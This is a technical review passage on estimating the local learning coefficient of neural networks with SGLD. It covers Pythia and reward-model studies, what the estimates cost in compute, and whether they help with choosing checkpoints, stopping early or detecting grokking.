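The count of constrained directions, taken at a high nβ, was more specific to each component. Changes in the count had a correlation of 0.47 with changes in the component's effect for the 118 components outside the bracket circuit, but only 0.09 for the 26 inside it. Ji and colleagues explain that an established component grows stronger along directions that the data already constrain, so the count doesn't change. A monitor built on such a count could miss a capability that grows through existing parts of the network.

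### A full-model estimate that follows the loss

Ji and colleagues also ran a much larger set of SGLD chains, covering every component, every layer and the full model at all 154 checkpoints. These chains used a very low nβ of 1.77 and almost no pull toward the checkpoint's weights. Across the checkpoints, the full-model estimate correlated at 0.989 with the negative of the ordinary loss for strings with two kinds of bracket, and at 0.991 for strings with four.

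The likely reason is that the sampler damages the model so badly that the sampled loss is about the same for every checkpoint. In that case, the estimate is a constant minus the checkpoint's loss, all multiplied by nβ. The best-fitting constants were 9.04 and 9.81 for the two kinds of string. A model that gave every token in Pythia's vocabulary the same probability would have a loss of 10.8, so the perturbed models were not much better than random guessing.

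The relation was much looser after the start of training. The assumption that the sampled loss is constant explained 86 and 92 percent of the variation in the estimates across all checkpoints, but only 18 and 49 percent from step 2,000 onwards. Only 12 of the 154 checkpoints come before that step, but they include the sharp initial drop in the loss. The unexplained variation later in training could be information that the loss doesn't contain, or it could be sampling error.

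Urdshals and colleagues started at step 2,000, so their results avoid the stretch of training where the relation is tightest, but their settings still raise the same suspicion. With nβ at 30, a checkpoint with a loss of 2.5 would get an estimate of about 250 if sampling reduced the model to random guessing, and their estimates are in the hundreds. If sampling did that much damage, the estimate would rise smoothly as the loss fell, and most of their curves look like that. Nobody has shown that this happened, but reporting the sampled losses alongside the estimates would show whether it did.

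Ji and colleagues had averaged over every step, including the burn-in. In the larger set of chains, averaging only the last 60 draws nearly doubled the estimates (median ratio 1.89) but barely changed the order of the components (median rank correlation 0.994). The loss was still rising during those draws in 90.5 percent of cases, so these chains had not settled.

As with the deep linear networks, that stable order is weaker support for monitoring than it seems, because the things being ranked differ so much in size. An MLP in this model has 16 times as many parameters as an attention head. The order of the components was also surprisingly insensitive to the data. Between synthetic strings and natural text, it had a median rank correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.35 for the effects of switching components off. This suggests that the unlocalized chains mostly registered general properties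 of the weights. (The evidence on whether these estimates rise when the model learns a feature is in "Detecting learning stages and anomalies during a run".)

### Weighing the two Pythia studies

The negative estimates are the result from Ji and colleagues that is least likely to carry over to other settings. Pythia learned from ordinary text and code, and on these bracket strings its final checkpoint picks the correct closing bracket only 59.5 percent of the time. Most of its errors are opening brackets, which would also be legal at 89 percent of the positions tested, but the loss counts only closing ones as correct. The sampler could therefore lower the loss by making closing brackets more likely. This means the checkpoint is on a slope of the loss, where theory would predict a negative estimate. Estimates on the Pile should be much less affected.

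The small dataset matters too, because at an nβ of 636, an average KL of 0.02 corresponds to an estimate of about 13. Any component with a higher true coefficient would tend to leave the region even under perfect sampling. With a million data points, that limit would be about 1,450. The samples would also reflect more than the prior despite the pull of 700,000, because γ/nβ would be about 10, as in Urdshals and colleagues' settings.

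Ji and colleagues tried higher values of nβ on seven components, using a slower sampler that accepts or rejects each step. Most chains converged up to an nβ of 10,000, but failures were concentrated at 100,000 and above. The estimates again matched pure curvature to within about 1 percent at the smallest displacements tested. A properly local estimate therefore seems possible with more data and a better sampler, but an engineer might learn little from it beyond what they could learn from curvature.

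The chains were short, but that doesn't explain how far they moved, because longer chains would have moved further. With γ at 100, the pull lets an unconstrained weight spread to about 0.1, and it had reached only 0.04 after 160 steps. The strictness of the 0.02 KL limit doesn't explain the result either, since the endpoints' median KL values were between 1.56 and 3.53, which would exceed even a limit many times looser.

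It is less clear how much of this applies to Urdshals and colleagues, who used preconditioned SGLD, a stronger pull and the model's own training data. But even with that pull, at γ = 300, an unconstrained weight can spread to about 0.06, more than twice the size of a typical weight in Pythia-1B. Their target distribution is therefore not local in Ji and colleagues' sense, however well the sampler works.

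The compression result is easy to explain without assuming that the estimate measures the LLC. The estimate uses SGLD to add random noise to the weights and measures how much the loss rises. The compression test measures how coarsely the weights can be rounded before the loss rises too much. Both measure robustness to changes in the weights, so they should agree whether or not either has much to do with the exponent in the volume law.

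A measure of robustness could still be useful for comparing checkpoints of one model. But the theorems about the LLC would no longer support it, so its usefulness would have to be shown empirically. An engineer can also test robustness more simply by rounding the weights or adding noise and then measuring the loss.

### Sampling a 9-billion-parameter reward model

The draws can be useful even if their average is not very informative about the LLC. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) sampled around a 9-billion-parameter reward model, a model that scores replies so that a chatbot can learn to give better ones. It was built from Google's Gemma 2 and trained on about 75,000 pairs of replies, with the preferred reply in each pair marked. Like many reward models, it favoured long and heavily formatted replies.

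Wang and colleagues ran SGLD around the trained model with nβ at 300, about a twentieth of the standard value for that much data. At each draw they recorded the loss on the training pairs and on groups of benchmark questions. If a training pair's loss tends to rise and fall with the loss on a benchmark group, giving that pair more weight in training should improve the model on that group. They used the covariances between these losses to reweight the training data and trained the model again.

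On the hard benchmark questions, where the worse reply was longer or more heavily formatted, accuracy rose from 42.4 to 56.6 percent. It fell from 87.6 to 73.6 percent where style favoured the better reply, and overall accuracy barely changed. Reweighting the pairs by length alone worked far worse, so the draws contained more than a crude signal about length. When Wang and colleagues retrained smaller and larger Gemma models with the same weights, accuracy on the hard questions rose by 16.0 and 13.6 points, but it rose by only 2.8 points on a Llama model.

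The weights also helped explain why accuracy on one group of safety questions had dropped by 44 points. Wang and colleagues traced much of the drop to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected reply was a short refusal. Restoring those pairs to their normal weight removed about two-thirds of the drop.

This is good evidence that SGLD draws can carry usable information at 9 billion parameters. It is much weaker evidence about the LLC, which Wang and colleagues don't report for this model. A covariance, like the variance that Cai proposed, needs no baseline. Wang and colleagues also needed only a useful direction for changing the data, and they chose the strength of the change by trying several values and checking the benchmarks. They acknowledge that the relation between their draws and the localized posterior is "not under good theoretical control".

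## What an estimate costs

A monitor has to repeat its estimate throughout a run. The compute this takes, as a share of training compute, depends mostly on how many examples the sampler processes for each estimate and how many the run trains on between estimates.

### The cost formula

Lau and colleagues put the cost of sampling at roughly one training step per SGLD step, because both compute one gradient on one minibatch. This gives a simple formula:

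overhead = (chains × steps per chain × minibatch size) / (examples trained on between two estimates)

An overhead of 1 means that sampling takes as much computation as the training it monitors. The number of parameters cancels out, because both sampling and training steps take more computation in a larger model. Dataset size doesn't appear in the ratio either, because SGLD uses minibatches. Furman and Lau found that SGLD was much faster than full-gradient sampling, especially on large datasets. Their largest dataset had 100,000 examples, so with minibatches of 32, each SGLD step processes about 1/3,000 as many examples as a full-gradient step.

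The steps in the formula include burn-in. Lau and colleagues kept only the last tenth of each ResNet18 chain, so they ran ten steps for every loss they used.

Computing the baseline loss adds to the computation used for sampling, but it needs only a forward pass through the network, which takes about a third of the computation of a training step on the same examples. For ResNet18, a pass over all 50,000 training images would add only 0.3 percent. A full pass is impractical for a language model trained on hundreds of billions of tokens, so Urdshals and colleagues used eight minibatches, or 256 passages of text.

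A baseline sample of 256 passages is adequate only at a low nβ. If the loss has a standard deviation of 0.5 across passages, the baseline average has a standard error of 0.03. An error of that size shifts the estimate by about 1 at their nβ of 30, but by about 2,300 at the standard nβ for a million data points. Computing the checkpoint's loss on the same minibatches as the sampler would cancel much of this error, but the additional forward pass would increase the compute for each step by a third.

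Theory also suggests that precision takes a lot of computation. *On the computational cost of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (2026) derives several regimes for how much SGLD needs. In one, SGLD needs only a fraction of the computation of full-gradient sampling, equal to the minibatch size divided by the dataset size. In another, the computation grows roughly with the inverse square of the permitted error, so halving the error takes about four times as much.

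### Two budgets

In the ResNet18 experiments on learning rate, Lau and colleagues made an estimate every 1,000 training steps. At 512 images per step, the network trained on 512,000 images between estimates. One sampling chain of 3,000 steps, with 2,048 images per step, processed 6.1 million images, or 12 times as many. Sampling therefore took about 92 percent of the computation in these runs.

Their experiments on batch size had an even wider range. They ran a 2,500-step chain every 2,500 training steps, always with 2,048 images per sampling step, while the training batches ranged from 16 to 1,024 images. The overhead ranged from 2 for the largest batches to 128 for the smallest. These costs were tolerable because the network is small: a whole experiment, including training, took an average of 88 minutes on one GPU. (What the estimates showed is in "Choosing a checkpoint or stopping early".)

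A language model usually trains on far more data between checkpoints than an LLC estimate processes. For example, a run like Pythia's trains on 2.1 billion tokens between checkpoints. Estimating the LLC with four chains of 1,000 steps each, at 65,536 tokens per step, processes 262 million tokens, an overhead of 12.5 percent.

Published estimates have mostly used shorter chains. Urdshals and colleagues ran 200-step chains on the smaller Pythia models and 100-step chains on the larger ones. At this checkpoint spacing, the overhead would be 2.5 percent for the 200-step chains and 1.25 percent for the 100-step chains. Lau and colleagues ran 20 chains of 200 steps on their 3.4-million-parameter language model. If each step used the training batch size of 100 passages, the estimate took 8 percent as much computation as the training run. Training the model and making the estimate took about 30 minutes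 on an A100 GPU.

The overhead can be much lower in a very large run. The K2 Team's 375-billion-parameter model has 68 released checkpoints, and its first training stage alone covered 15.1 trillion tokens, so the checkpoints are on average at least 220 billion tokens apart. Running the illustration's four chains at each checkpoint would add about 0.1 percent to the training computation. At this scale, the hardware and the delay are bigger problems than the total computation.

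### Hardware time and delay

Urdshals and colleagues report that one estimate for the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model took about 3.5 hours on an H200, a GPU with 141 gigabytes of memory. The sampler processed 26 million tokens, or about 2,100 per second. A training job running at 40 percent of the chip's peak 16-bit speed would process the same tokens in about 46 minutes. The sampler may have been slower because it used higher numerical precision or had too little memory to process large batches efficiently.

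At that training speed, 2.1 billion tokens would take 61 GPU-hours, so a 3.5-hour estimate would add nearly 6 percent overhead instead of 1.25 percent. Better software could probably close much of this gap, but a budget based on the formula alone may be too low by a factor of four or five.

The delay depends on how many GPUs the sampler has. If 64 H200s trained this model, they would produce a new checkpoint about once an hour. A single GPU would finish its estimate nearly four checkpoints later. With four GPUs, one per chain, the estimate would take 53 minutes, just fast enough to finish before the next checkpoint. Chains of 1,000 steps would take almost nine hours on the same four GPUs. Adding more GPUs could help only by splitting up each minibatch, because the steps within a chain must run one after another.

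### Memory

SGLD has to store the checkpoint's weights as well as the current ones, since the localizing pull depends on the distance between them. It also stores a gradient for every parameter. Preconditioned SGLD adds a running average of squared gradients, for a total of four numbers per parameter. Training with Adam takes about the same memory, since it stores the weights, the gradient and two running averages.

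Storing four 32-bit numbers per parameter takes 110 gigabytes for a model with 6.9 billion parameters, which leaves about 30 gigabytes of an H200's memory for everything else. A model with 375 billion parameters would need 6,000 gigabytes, or 43 H200s, before it processed any text. If several chains run at once, each needs its own working weights, gradients and running averages. Running them in sequence saves memory but takes longer.

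If the sampler shares the training GPUs, the training job has to pause and move its optimizer data elsewhere. Running the sampler on separate GPUs avoids the pause, but the team has to reserve enough hardware to hold a second copy of the model.

### Larger models may need longer chains

The number of parameters cancels out of the formula only if the number of steps stays the same, but the larger deep linear networks needed smaller steps and longer chains (see "How the sampler's settings change the answer"). Lau and colleagues suggest that μ-parameterization, a way of scaling networks that lets small and large models share training settings, might reduce the problem.

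Urdshals and colleagues also reduced the step size for larger Pythia models, but shortened the chains. The table shows the chain lengths needed to keep step size times chain length the same as for the smallest model. The overhead is for four chains, 65,536 tokens per step and 2.1 billion tokens between checkpoints.

| Pythia model | Step size | Steps used | Overhead | Steps to match the 14M model | Overhead |
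|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 0.001 | 200 | 2.5% | 200 | 2.5% |
| 160M and 410M | 0.0001 | 200 | 2.5% | 2,000 | 25% |
| 1B and 1.4B | 0.00003 | 100 | 1.25% | 6,667 | 83% |
| 2.8B | 0.00001 | 100 | 1.25% | 20,000 | 250% |
| 6.9B | 0.000003 | 100 | 1.25% | 66,667 | 833% |

At the reported speed, the matched estimate for the largest model would take 97 days on one H200. This figure is probably too high, because the preconditioner also adjusts the step sizes, and larger models tend to have smaller gradients per parameter, which makes the effective steps larger than the table suggests. Still, the low overhead at 6.9 billion parameters comes from short chains, and nobody has shown that 100 steps are enough.

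### Calibration runs

Someone has to find settings that work before making the first estimate. Lau and colleagues say their calibration runs did not significantly affect the total compute they used. But they could reuse one calibration across a whole set of training runs, and their ResNet18 study had 208 experiments.

A team with one large run can't spread the compute for choosing settings over several runs. Trying five step sizes and five values of nβ at three checkpoints would take 75 estimates, about half as many as measuring every thousandth step of a 143,000-step run. For the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, the search would take about 260 GPU-hours. The team could reduce this by using one chain per setting and stopping chains as soon as they diverge.

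Preconditioned SGLD should also make the search take less compute, because it tolerates a wider range of step sizes and a coarser grid could be enough. Hitchcock and Hoogland found this advantage again when they sampled a single attention head in a four-layer transformer, where preconditioned SGLD, unlike plain SGLD, gave consistent curves over training.

### Ways to save

The easiest way to save computation is to measure less often. Using every tenth checkpoint would reduce the overhead in the illustration from 12.5 to 1.25 percent. But if something changed just after a measurement, training would continue for another 21 billion tokens before the next estimate began. A compromise is to measure often early in training, when networks change fastest, and less often later. Pythia's checkpoints already follow this pattern, with gaps that double up to step 512 and a checkpoint every 1,000 steps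 after that.

Shorter chains reduce computation and delay, but they tend to lower the estimate. Running one chain instead of four saves three-quarters of the computation without adding bias, but it makes the estimate noisier and leaves no way to check whether chains agree. Smaller minibatches also save computation, but they add gradient noise that can raise the estimate.

The sampler can also perturb only one component, such as an attention head. This saves most of the extra memory, because the sampler stores a second copy and a running average of only that component's weights. It saves less computation, because each step still runs the full network forward and backpropagates the gradient from the output to the component. A step therefore takes between about a third and two-thirds as much computation as a normal one, depending on how deep in the network the component is.

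The saving in compute disappears if the monitor has to cover every component. Ji and colleagues studied 144 components of Pythia-1B. If each takes half the compute of a full-model estimate, sampling all of them would take as much as 72 full-model estimates. Even with chains of 100 steps, that would be 90 percent of the compute used for training between checkpoints. Sampling a few components is feasible, but the monitor could then miss a change in any of the others.

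Sampling saved checkpoints on separate GPUs doesn't slow the training run or bias the estimate. It still takes the same amount of computation, and the result always arrives after training has moved past the checkpoint. That delay doesn't matter when choosing a checkpoint after the run. If the estimate is used for alerts, the team has to decide how much training it is willing to discard if it goes back to the checkpoint that triggered the warning.

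### The price of other signals

Several other signals take far less compute. The table compares them using one training step on 65,536 tokens as the unit of compute. The illustrative run has 32,000 such steps between checkpoints. The sample sizes for the other signals are assumptions chosen to make the comparison concrete.

| Signal | Work per checkpoint | Approximate cost in steps |
|---|---|---|
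| Gradient norm | Sum the squares of a gradient that training already computes | Close to 0 |
| Validation loss | 8 forward passes | 3 |
| Loss after rounding the weights | 8 forward passes for one fixed grid | 3 |
| Loss after adding noise | 8 forward passes, each with new noise | 3 |
| Critical sharpness | Fewer than 10 forward passes | Under 4 |
| Fisher or Hessian trace | 64 random directions | 130 |
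| LLC estimate, as for large Pythia models | 4 chains of 100 steps, plus the baseline | 400 |
| LLC estimate, as in the illustration | 4 chains of 1,000 steps | 4,000 |

*A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026), a paper from Meta, introduces critical sharpness. Researchers usually measure sharpness by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which is the greatest curvature of the loss in any direction. The paper calls measuring this directly prohibitive for large language models. Critical sharpness takes less compute and uses the direction of the current training update, which a training job already has. A variant measures the curvature of one loss while the model trains on another, for example to study the move from pretraining to fine-tuning.

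Averaging the curvature along many random directions gives an estimate of the trace. Each direction requires one Hessian-vector product, which takes about as much computation as two training steps. Ji and colleagues used this method for each component. They also estimated the whole spread of curvatures with the Lanczos method, which takes 32 of these products for each random starting vector. Estimating the spread takes more computation than estimating the trace, but it gives the quadratic part of the LLC estimate for every choice of nβ and γ without further sampling.

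Rounding and noise are the closest substitutes, since they also test robustness to changes in the weights. Urdshals and colleagues don't report how long their compression tests took. Their version needed more computation than the one in the table because they searched for the best rounding range and the coarsest grid that kept the loss within a limit. A monitor could fix the range and grid at the start and record the loss at each checkpoint, although a fixed range might not suit later checkpoints if the weights grow.

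An LLC estimate takes at least a hundred times as much compute as measuring the loss after rounding the weights or adding noise to them, and about three times as much as estimating the trace. To justify the extra compute, it would have to provide information that these measurements don't. The case for that is weak so far, because Ji and colleagues found that curvature accounted for almost all of the LLC estimate on Pythia-1B when the perturbed weights stayed where the model's predictions were preserved.

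### Software and adoption

The main software is *DevInterp* (Snell, Wind and colleagues, 2026), a free Python library from Timaeus, a research organisation for developmental interpretability. Version 2.0 can estimate the LLC with a single function call. Its example uses four chains of 200 draws at an nβ of 30. A demonstration script runs on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open language model.

The function returns each chain's estimate, the average estimate, and the loss at every step, so a monitor could check for failed chains automatically. The library can restrict sampling to a layer or an attention head in more than 85 types of model. It takes a next-token language model and text cut into sequences of equal length, though users can supply their own loss function.

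Some of the library's features require extra compute, such as recording the loss on other datasets at every draw. The library's example does this with five batches of code per draw. If those batches were as large as the sampler's minibatch, the extra forward passes would take about 1.7 times as much compute as the sampling step.

Getting reliable results still takes expertise. On the page for an earlier version of its *devinterp* package, Timaeus called LLC estimation "currently more of an art than a science", and it still warns in the current version that all sampling is sensitive to its settings. Documentation for an earlier version describes a tool for sweeping the step size and inverse temperature. It includes an option for DeepSpeed, a library for training models across many GPUs. A monitor for a model too large for one GPU would need similar support.

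None of the work discussed here documents a developer of large models using LLC estimates to monitor its own training runs. Timaeus does report giving talks about the research at DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, funded the Pythia compression study.

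## Choosing a checkpoint or stopping early

In theory, the LLC should help with choosing a checkpoint because it determines how well a Bayesian learner predicts new data. Experiments on small networks partly support this, but most compare finished networks from different runs, while choosing a checkpoint requires comparing checkpoints from the same run.

### What a lower LLC is worth

*Math for AI safety* (2026) restates Watanabe's theorem that a Bayesian learner's expected generalization error is about λ/n. This error measures how far the learner's predictions are from the true distribution, in nats per data point.

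The formula follows from the free energy, which is roughly nLₙ(w*) + λ log n. Free energy is also the total loss a Bayesian learner accumulates by predicting each data point before seeing it. One more data point raises the complexity term, λ log n, by λ log(n + 1) − λ log n, or about λ/n.

Free energy also determines which of two solutions the learner favours. Suppose one solution has a loss that is higher by ΔL but an LLC that is lower by Δλ. The learner favours this simpler solution as long as

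n × ΔL < Δλ × log n

The left side grows faster than the right, so with enough data the learner switches to the more accurate solution. For the pentagon and hexagon solutions described earlier, the losses differ by 0.0205 and the coefficients by 1.5. If we ignore the smaller terms in the free energy, the switch happens at about 450 data points.

In a large training run, the loss term dominates the free energy. At n = 10¹², a loss difference of one millionth of a nat changes the free energy by a million. Since log n is 27.6, an LLC difference would have to be about 36,000 to offset that change. The table shows how much the LLC difference needed to offset a given loss difference depends on the amount of data.

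| Training data | Data points | Loss difference that balances an LLC difference of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Modular addition, in the grokking experiments below | 1,123 | 0.63 |
| CIFAR-10 images | 50,000 | 0.022 |
| A large language model's training text | 10¹² | 0.000000003 |

Published estimates for the Pythia models are only in the hundreds. With estimates of that size, the formula for a trillion-token run would rank checkpoints in the same order as loss alone, except when their losses were almost exactly tied. Nobody measures loss precisely enough to identify such ties. If the difference between two checkpoints' losses has a standard deviation of 0.1 from token to token, a comparison on 10 million tokens has a standard error of 0.00003, which has the same effect in the formula as an LLC difference of 1.1 million.

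The true coefficients may be far larger than the estimates. The LLC of a model with 7 billion parameters can be as high as 3.5 billion, and a difference of 1 percent of that maximum would offset about 0.001 nats of loss. Such a difference in the LLC could matter when two checkpoints are close in loss, but no current method can measure it.

### From a Bayesian average to one network

The learner in the theorem averages the predictions of every parameter setting, weighted by posterior probability. In the interview with Filan, Murfet calls the resulting predictor "radically intractable" to find or use. A related quantity, the Gibbs generalization error, is the average error of individual settings drawn from the posterior. That is closer to what engineers mean by test error, but training with SGD produces a single setting, and nobody has shown that it behaves like a typical draw from the posterior.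 Murfet says that researchers haven't addressed this gap very systematically.

The theorem also describes learning as the number of examples, n, grows, whereas many training runs go over the same data repeatedly, so n stays fixed while the network changes. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* therefore separates the question of which of two solutions a Bayesian learner would favour from the question of when SGD will move from one to the other. The theory addresses the first question. Someone deciding whether to stop a run needs an answer to the second, which depends on the dynamics of training.

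Murfet expects the theory to be most useful when training could end at either of two similar solutions, one simpler and one more accurate. In the toy network with the polygon solutions, SGD seemed to end at the solutions that the Bayesian theory favours. When two solutions are in distant parts of parameter space, the outcome depends on the whole path of training, and the theory gives much less guidance.

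Even for a Bayesian learner, a lower LLC is better only among solutions that fit equally well. Two checkpoints from the same run rarely fit equally well unless the training loss has stopped falling.

### Image classifiers trained in different ways

Lau and colleagues ran the best-known experiments on the LLC and test accuracy. They trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and varied one training setting at a time:

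- five learning rates, from 0.005 to 0.2
- seven batch sizes, from 16 to 1,024
- ten values of momentum, from 0 to 0.9 (momentum carries part of each training step over into the next)

They repeated every run with five seeds, which changed the initial weights, the course of training and the sampler's noise. All runs used the same split of images into training and test sets.

Lau and colleagues found that networks trained with higher learning rates, smaller batches or higher momentum had lower LLC estimates and higher test accuracy. The training loss reached zero in most runs, so it couldn't be used to tell the better networks from the worse ones. They repeated the learning-rate and batch-size experiments with momentum and got much the same results. Stronger penalties on large weights also lowered the estimates.

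This is encouraging because the networks fitted the training data about equally well, and that is when the theory favours a lower LLC. But the experiments compare whole runs, and a higher learning rate might lower the estimate and raise accuracy for separate reasons. The estimate would then rank the learning rates correctly but couldn't help anyone choose between steps 20,000 and 30,000 of a single run. A more direct test would check whether, among the five seeds at one learning rate, the network with the lowest estimate is also the most accurate. Lau and colleagues report averages over seeds, which don't show this.

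The pattern isn't specific to the LLC either. Larger learning rates and smaller batches also reduce another measure, geometric complexity, and the LLC experiments follow the design of an earlier study of that measure. Any quantity that responds to these settings in the same direction would have passed the test.

### Choosing a model to fine-tune

The work that comes closest to testing checkpoint selection is on transfer learning, where engineers pretrain a network on a large dataset and fine-tune it on a smaller one. *A Bayesian Model Selection Criterion for Selecting Pretraining Checkpoints* (Munn and Wei, 2024) proposes choosing the checkpoint with the lowest free energy on the downstream task. A checkpoint has low free energy if many parameter settings near it perform well on the new data.

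The argument is stronger here than for pretraining because m, the number of downstream examples, is often small. The downstream free energy is about m times the lowest downstream loss near the checkpoint, plus λ log m. With 5,000 examples, an LLC difference of 100 would balance a loss difference of 0.17. A checkpoint with a noticeably higher loss could therefore be the better choice if its LLC is sufficiently lower. However, λ here is the coefficient for the downstream loss, which can differ from the one for the pretraining loss.

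Engineers often don't know the downstream task in advance, so Munn and Wei use the free energy on the pretraining data as a substitute. They prove that it limits the downstream free energy if the two data distributions are related in certain ways. In their experiments, they varied the learning rate, batch size and momentum during pretraining, and networks with lower pretraining free energy reached higher accuracy after fine-tuning, averaged over five seeds. Free energy also correlated with this accuracy more strongly than did the other pretraining measures they tried.

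This supports choosing a checkpoint by its free energy, which includes the loss, and not by the LLC alone. The checkpoints shown in the main comparison all come from the ends of pretraining runs with different settings, as in the ResNet18 experiments. The theory also defines a checkpoint as a local minimum of the test loss, and a checkpoint from the middle of a run generally isn't one.

The estimator makes a free-energy rule simple to apply. At the standard temperature, adding λ̂ log n to a checkpoint's total loss cancels the checkpoint's own loss and leaves n times the average loss of the settings sampled around it. The rule then amounts to choosing the checkpoint with the lowest such average. This avoids the uncertain baseline discussed earlier, although the sampler's pull towards the checkpoint still affects the result.

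Curvature may again be an alternative that needs less compute. Munn and Wei describe earlier work by Liu and colleagues, who found that language models with a lower Hessian trace of the pretraining loss tended to have better downstream accuracy.

### Grokking

Grokking is the clearest case where training loss doesn't reveal a large change in test performance. The network first memorizes its training examples and does badly on new ones. Training then continues with almost no visible progress until test accuracy rises sharply, sometimes much later. Engineers who stopped the run before that rise would discard a network that would have generalized with more training.

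The standard task is modular addition, in which the network receives two whole numbers below some p and must output the remainder when their sum is divided by p. Panickssery and Vaintrob (*Investigating the Learning Coefficient of Modular Addition*, 2023) estimated the LLC of networks with about 500 to 8,000 neurons trained on this task. For comparison, they trained networks of the same design on random tables of answers, which a network can only memorize.

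In the fully trained networks, the estimate grew in proportion to p for addition and roughly in proportion to p² for the random tables. A network can reuse one rule for all additions, but the random table it has to memorize grows with the number of pairs. The estimates for addition were within a factor of two of the theoretical value and barely depended on how many copies of the adding mechanism a network had learned. Among networks of the same design, those that had memorized a table had higher estimates than those that had learned to add. However, the random tables were tested only up to p = 40, and Panickssery and Vaintrob trust those results most up to p = 25.

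Panickssery and Vaintrob also estimated the local learning coefficient during training, adjusting the temperature and keeping the sampler from moving along the gradient of the loss. The estimates closely followed the loss on held-out pairs, even though the sampler used only training data. They warn that these estimates depend much more on the sampler's settings than estimates for fully trained networks do.

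Two later studies used more networks. Both trained on 40 percent of the possible pairs for p = 53, which is about 1,120 examples.

| | December 2025 study | March 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 500, of which 168 grokked | 100 seeds for the main experiment |
| When the LLC was estimated | Once before and once after grokking | Throughout training |
| Step size ε | 0.003 | 0.0001 |
| Localization strength γ | 5 | 5 |
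| Sampling steps | 500 | 3 chains of 600 draws, after 100 burn-in steps |

The December study, *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tested whether the change in free energy predicts how long a network takes to go from memorizing to generalizing. The fit was weak, and the slope was negative. The paper counts the negative slope as support, although its formula as printed implies a positive one. In a second experiment, on 60 toy networks, the sign of the slope depended on how the transitions were detected, and the paper calls that result inconclusive.

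Even a strong fit would not have helped anyone decide when to stop, because the calculation requires the LLC after grokking. An estimate made on the plateau would be more useful if it could separate the networks that will grok from those that won't. The study did not test this, because it estimated the LLC only for the 168 networks that grokked and not for the 332 that never did.

The March study, *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking*, used two-layer networks with 1,024 hidden units. The average estimate rose while the networks were memorizing, then fell as validation accuracy climbed. The same pattern appeared with other widths, training settings and values of p. Higher learning rates shortened the delay before generalization and lowered the estimate's peak, but this is another comparison between runs.

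### Whether the estimate moves first

In the March study, the estimate peaked before validation accuracy jumped, but it also closely mirrored the validation loss. A network's loss on new examples can improve for some time before its top answers become correct, so the estimate may not give any earlier warning than the validation loss does. The paper gives no lead times for individual runs, and we can't work them out from an average over 100 seeds.

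Panickssery and Vaintrob's results don't show the LLC estimate changing before generalization either. A commenter on their post noted that the test loss rose over the first five checkpoints and then fell sharply, but couldn't tell from the LLC curve when generalization began. The estimate started rising faster around then, but the commenter thought the falling training loss might explain that.

A peak is also hard to use during training, because an engineer can recognize it only after the estimate has fallen for a while. Before the peak, the engineer would see a rising estimate and a network that doesn't generalize, and couldn't tell whether the rise was about to end.

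The March study also tracked the Hessian trace, using 100 random directions at each measurement. The trace and the LLC estimate stayed closely aligned until the end of grokking, and both peaked before accuracy rose. With equal batch sizes, the trace would take about a tenth of the compute that the LLC estimate does. Only after grokking did the two diverge, with the LLC estimate falling further to a plateau while the trace began to rise. This is evidence that the LLC estimate can contain information that total curvature doesn't, but accuracy had already levelled off by then, so the difference came too late to help with choosing a checkpoint or stopping early.

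The norm of the weights takes even less compute to measure. In the usual setup for grokking on handwritten digits, it falls as the network generalizes. But *Progress Measures for Grokking on Real-World Tasks* (2024) changed the loss so that the norm rose during generalization, and the network still grokked. A falling norm is therefore not a reliable sign of generalization across setups, and the LLC estimate has a similar problem.

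### Picking the lowest estimate

In ordinary training, a network usually becomes more complex as it learns, which Murfet describes as "accepting a more complex solution in exchange for it being more accurate". In the toy polygon networks, for example, the loss fell and the LLC rose, both in steps. Keeping the checkpoint with the lowest LLC estimate therefore fails in ordinary training, although the ResNet18 and grokking results suggest that rule.

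Cai's five digit classifiers show why choosing the checkpoint with the lowest estimate fails. Their average estimate was lowest, and far below zero, after the first epoch, so the rule would choose networks that had barely begun to learn. If the engineer discarded negative estimates, the rule would still choose some of the earliest checkpoints with positive ones. The choice would also depend on the estimator. Cai's corrected variance measure fell early in training and rose again later in 19 of 20 combinations of network and localization strength, so the same rule applied to that measure would pick a checkpoint from the middle of the run.

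The direction differs from one comparison to another:

| Comparison | Network that predicts better | Its LLC estimate |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 with different training settings | Higher learning rate, smaller batch or higher momentum | Lower |
| Modular addition, after the peak | Later checkpoint | Lower |
| Modular addition at different widths | All generalize | Higher for wider networks |
| Toy polygon networks during training | Later checkpoint | Higher |
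| Pythia, steps 2,000 to 90,000 | Later checkpoint | Mostly higher |
| Learning a sine-like function | Linear model built from waves | Higher than a wide network's |

The last row comes from a footnote in the December study. A wide network meant to represent memorization had a lower LLC estimate than a small model designed for the task. The wide network had so many redundant parameters that its LLC was low despite its poor solution. The same problem appears in Lau and colleagues' toy model, where a random lookup table has a lower coefficient than a simple function.

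Theory gives weaker support than the March study suggests for its proposal that, in grokking, generalizing solutions have a lower coefficient than memorizing ones. For the study's networks with p = 53 and 1,024 hidden units, its formulas give the opposite order, with a coefficient of at most 27,136 for a memorizing solution and 80,896 for a typical generalizing one. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because the memorizing formula treats the first layer as frozen. The study also notes that a trained network may not use all its units, which would lower the second figure, but the order would reverse only if the network used less than about a third of them.

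A more defensible rule would be to choose the checkpoint with the lowest estimate only among checkpoints of one network that have almost the same training loss and are close to a minimum. The late stages of grokking meet these conditions. Fine-tuning for many passes over a small dataset might too, although none of these studies tested it. Pretraining on a fresh stream of text doesn't, because the loss usually keeps falling until the end.

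### Comparison with validation loss

None of these studies used LLC estimates to choose a checkpoint or stop a run and then compared the result with a choice based on validation loss. Validation loss is hard to beat for these decisions because it directly measures performance on new data and takes only a few forward passes to compute. If the validation data resemble the intended use, a lower loss is better whatever the network's size or stage of training.

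The LLC estimate needs only training data, which could be an advantage when data are too scarce to hold any back. This advantage matters little in large pretraining runs. When a model sees each passage only once, the loss on every new batch comes from text it hasn't trained on yet, so the training log already records a held-out loss.

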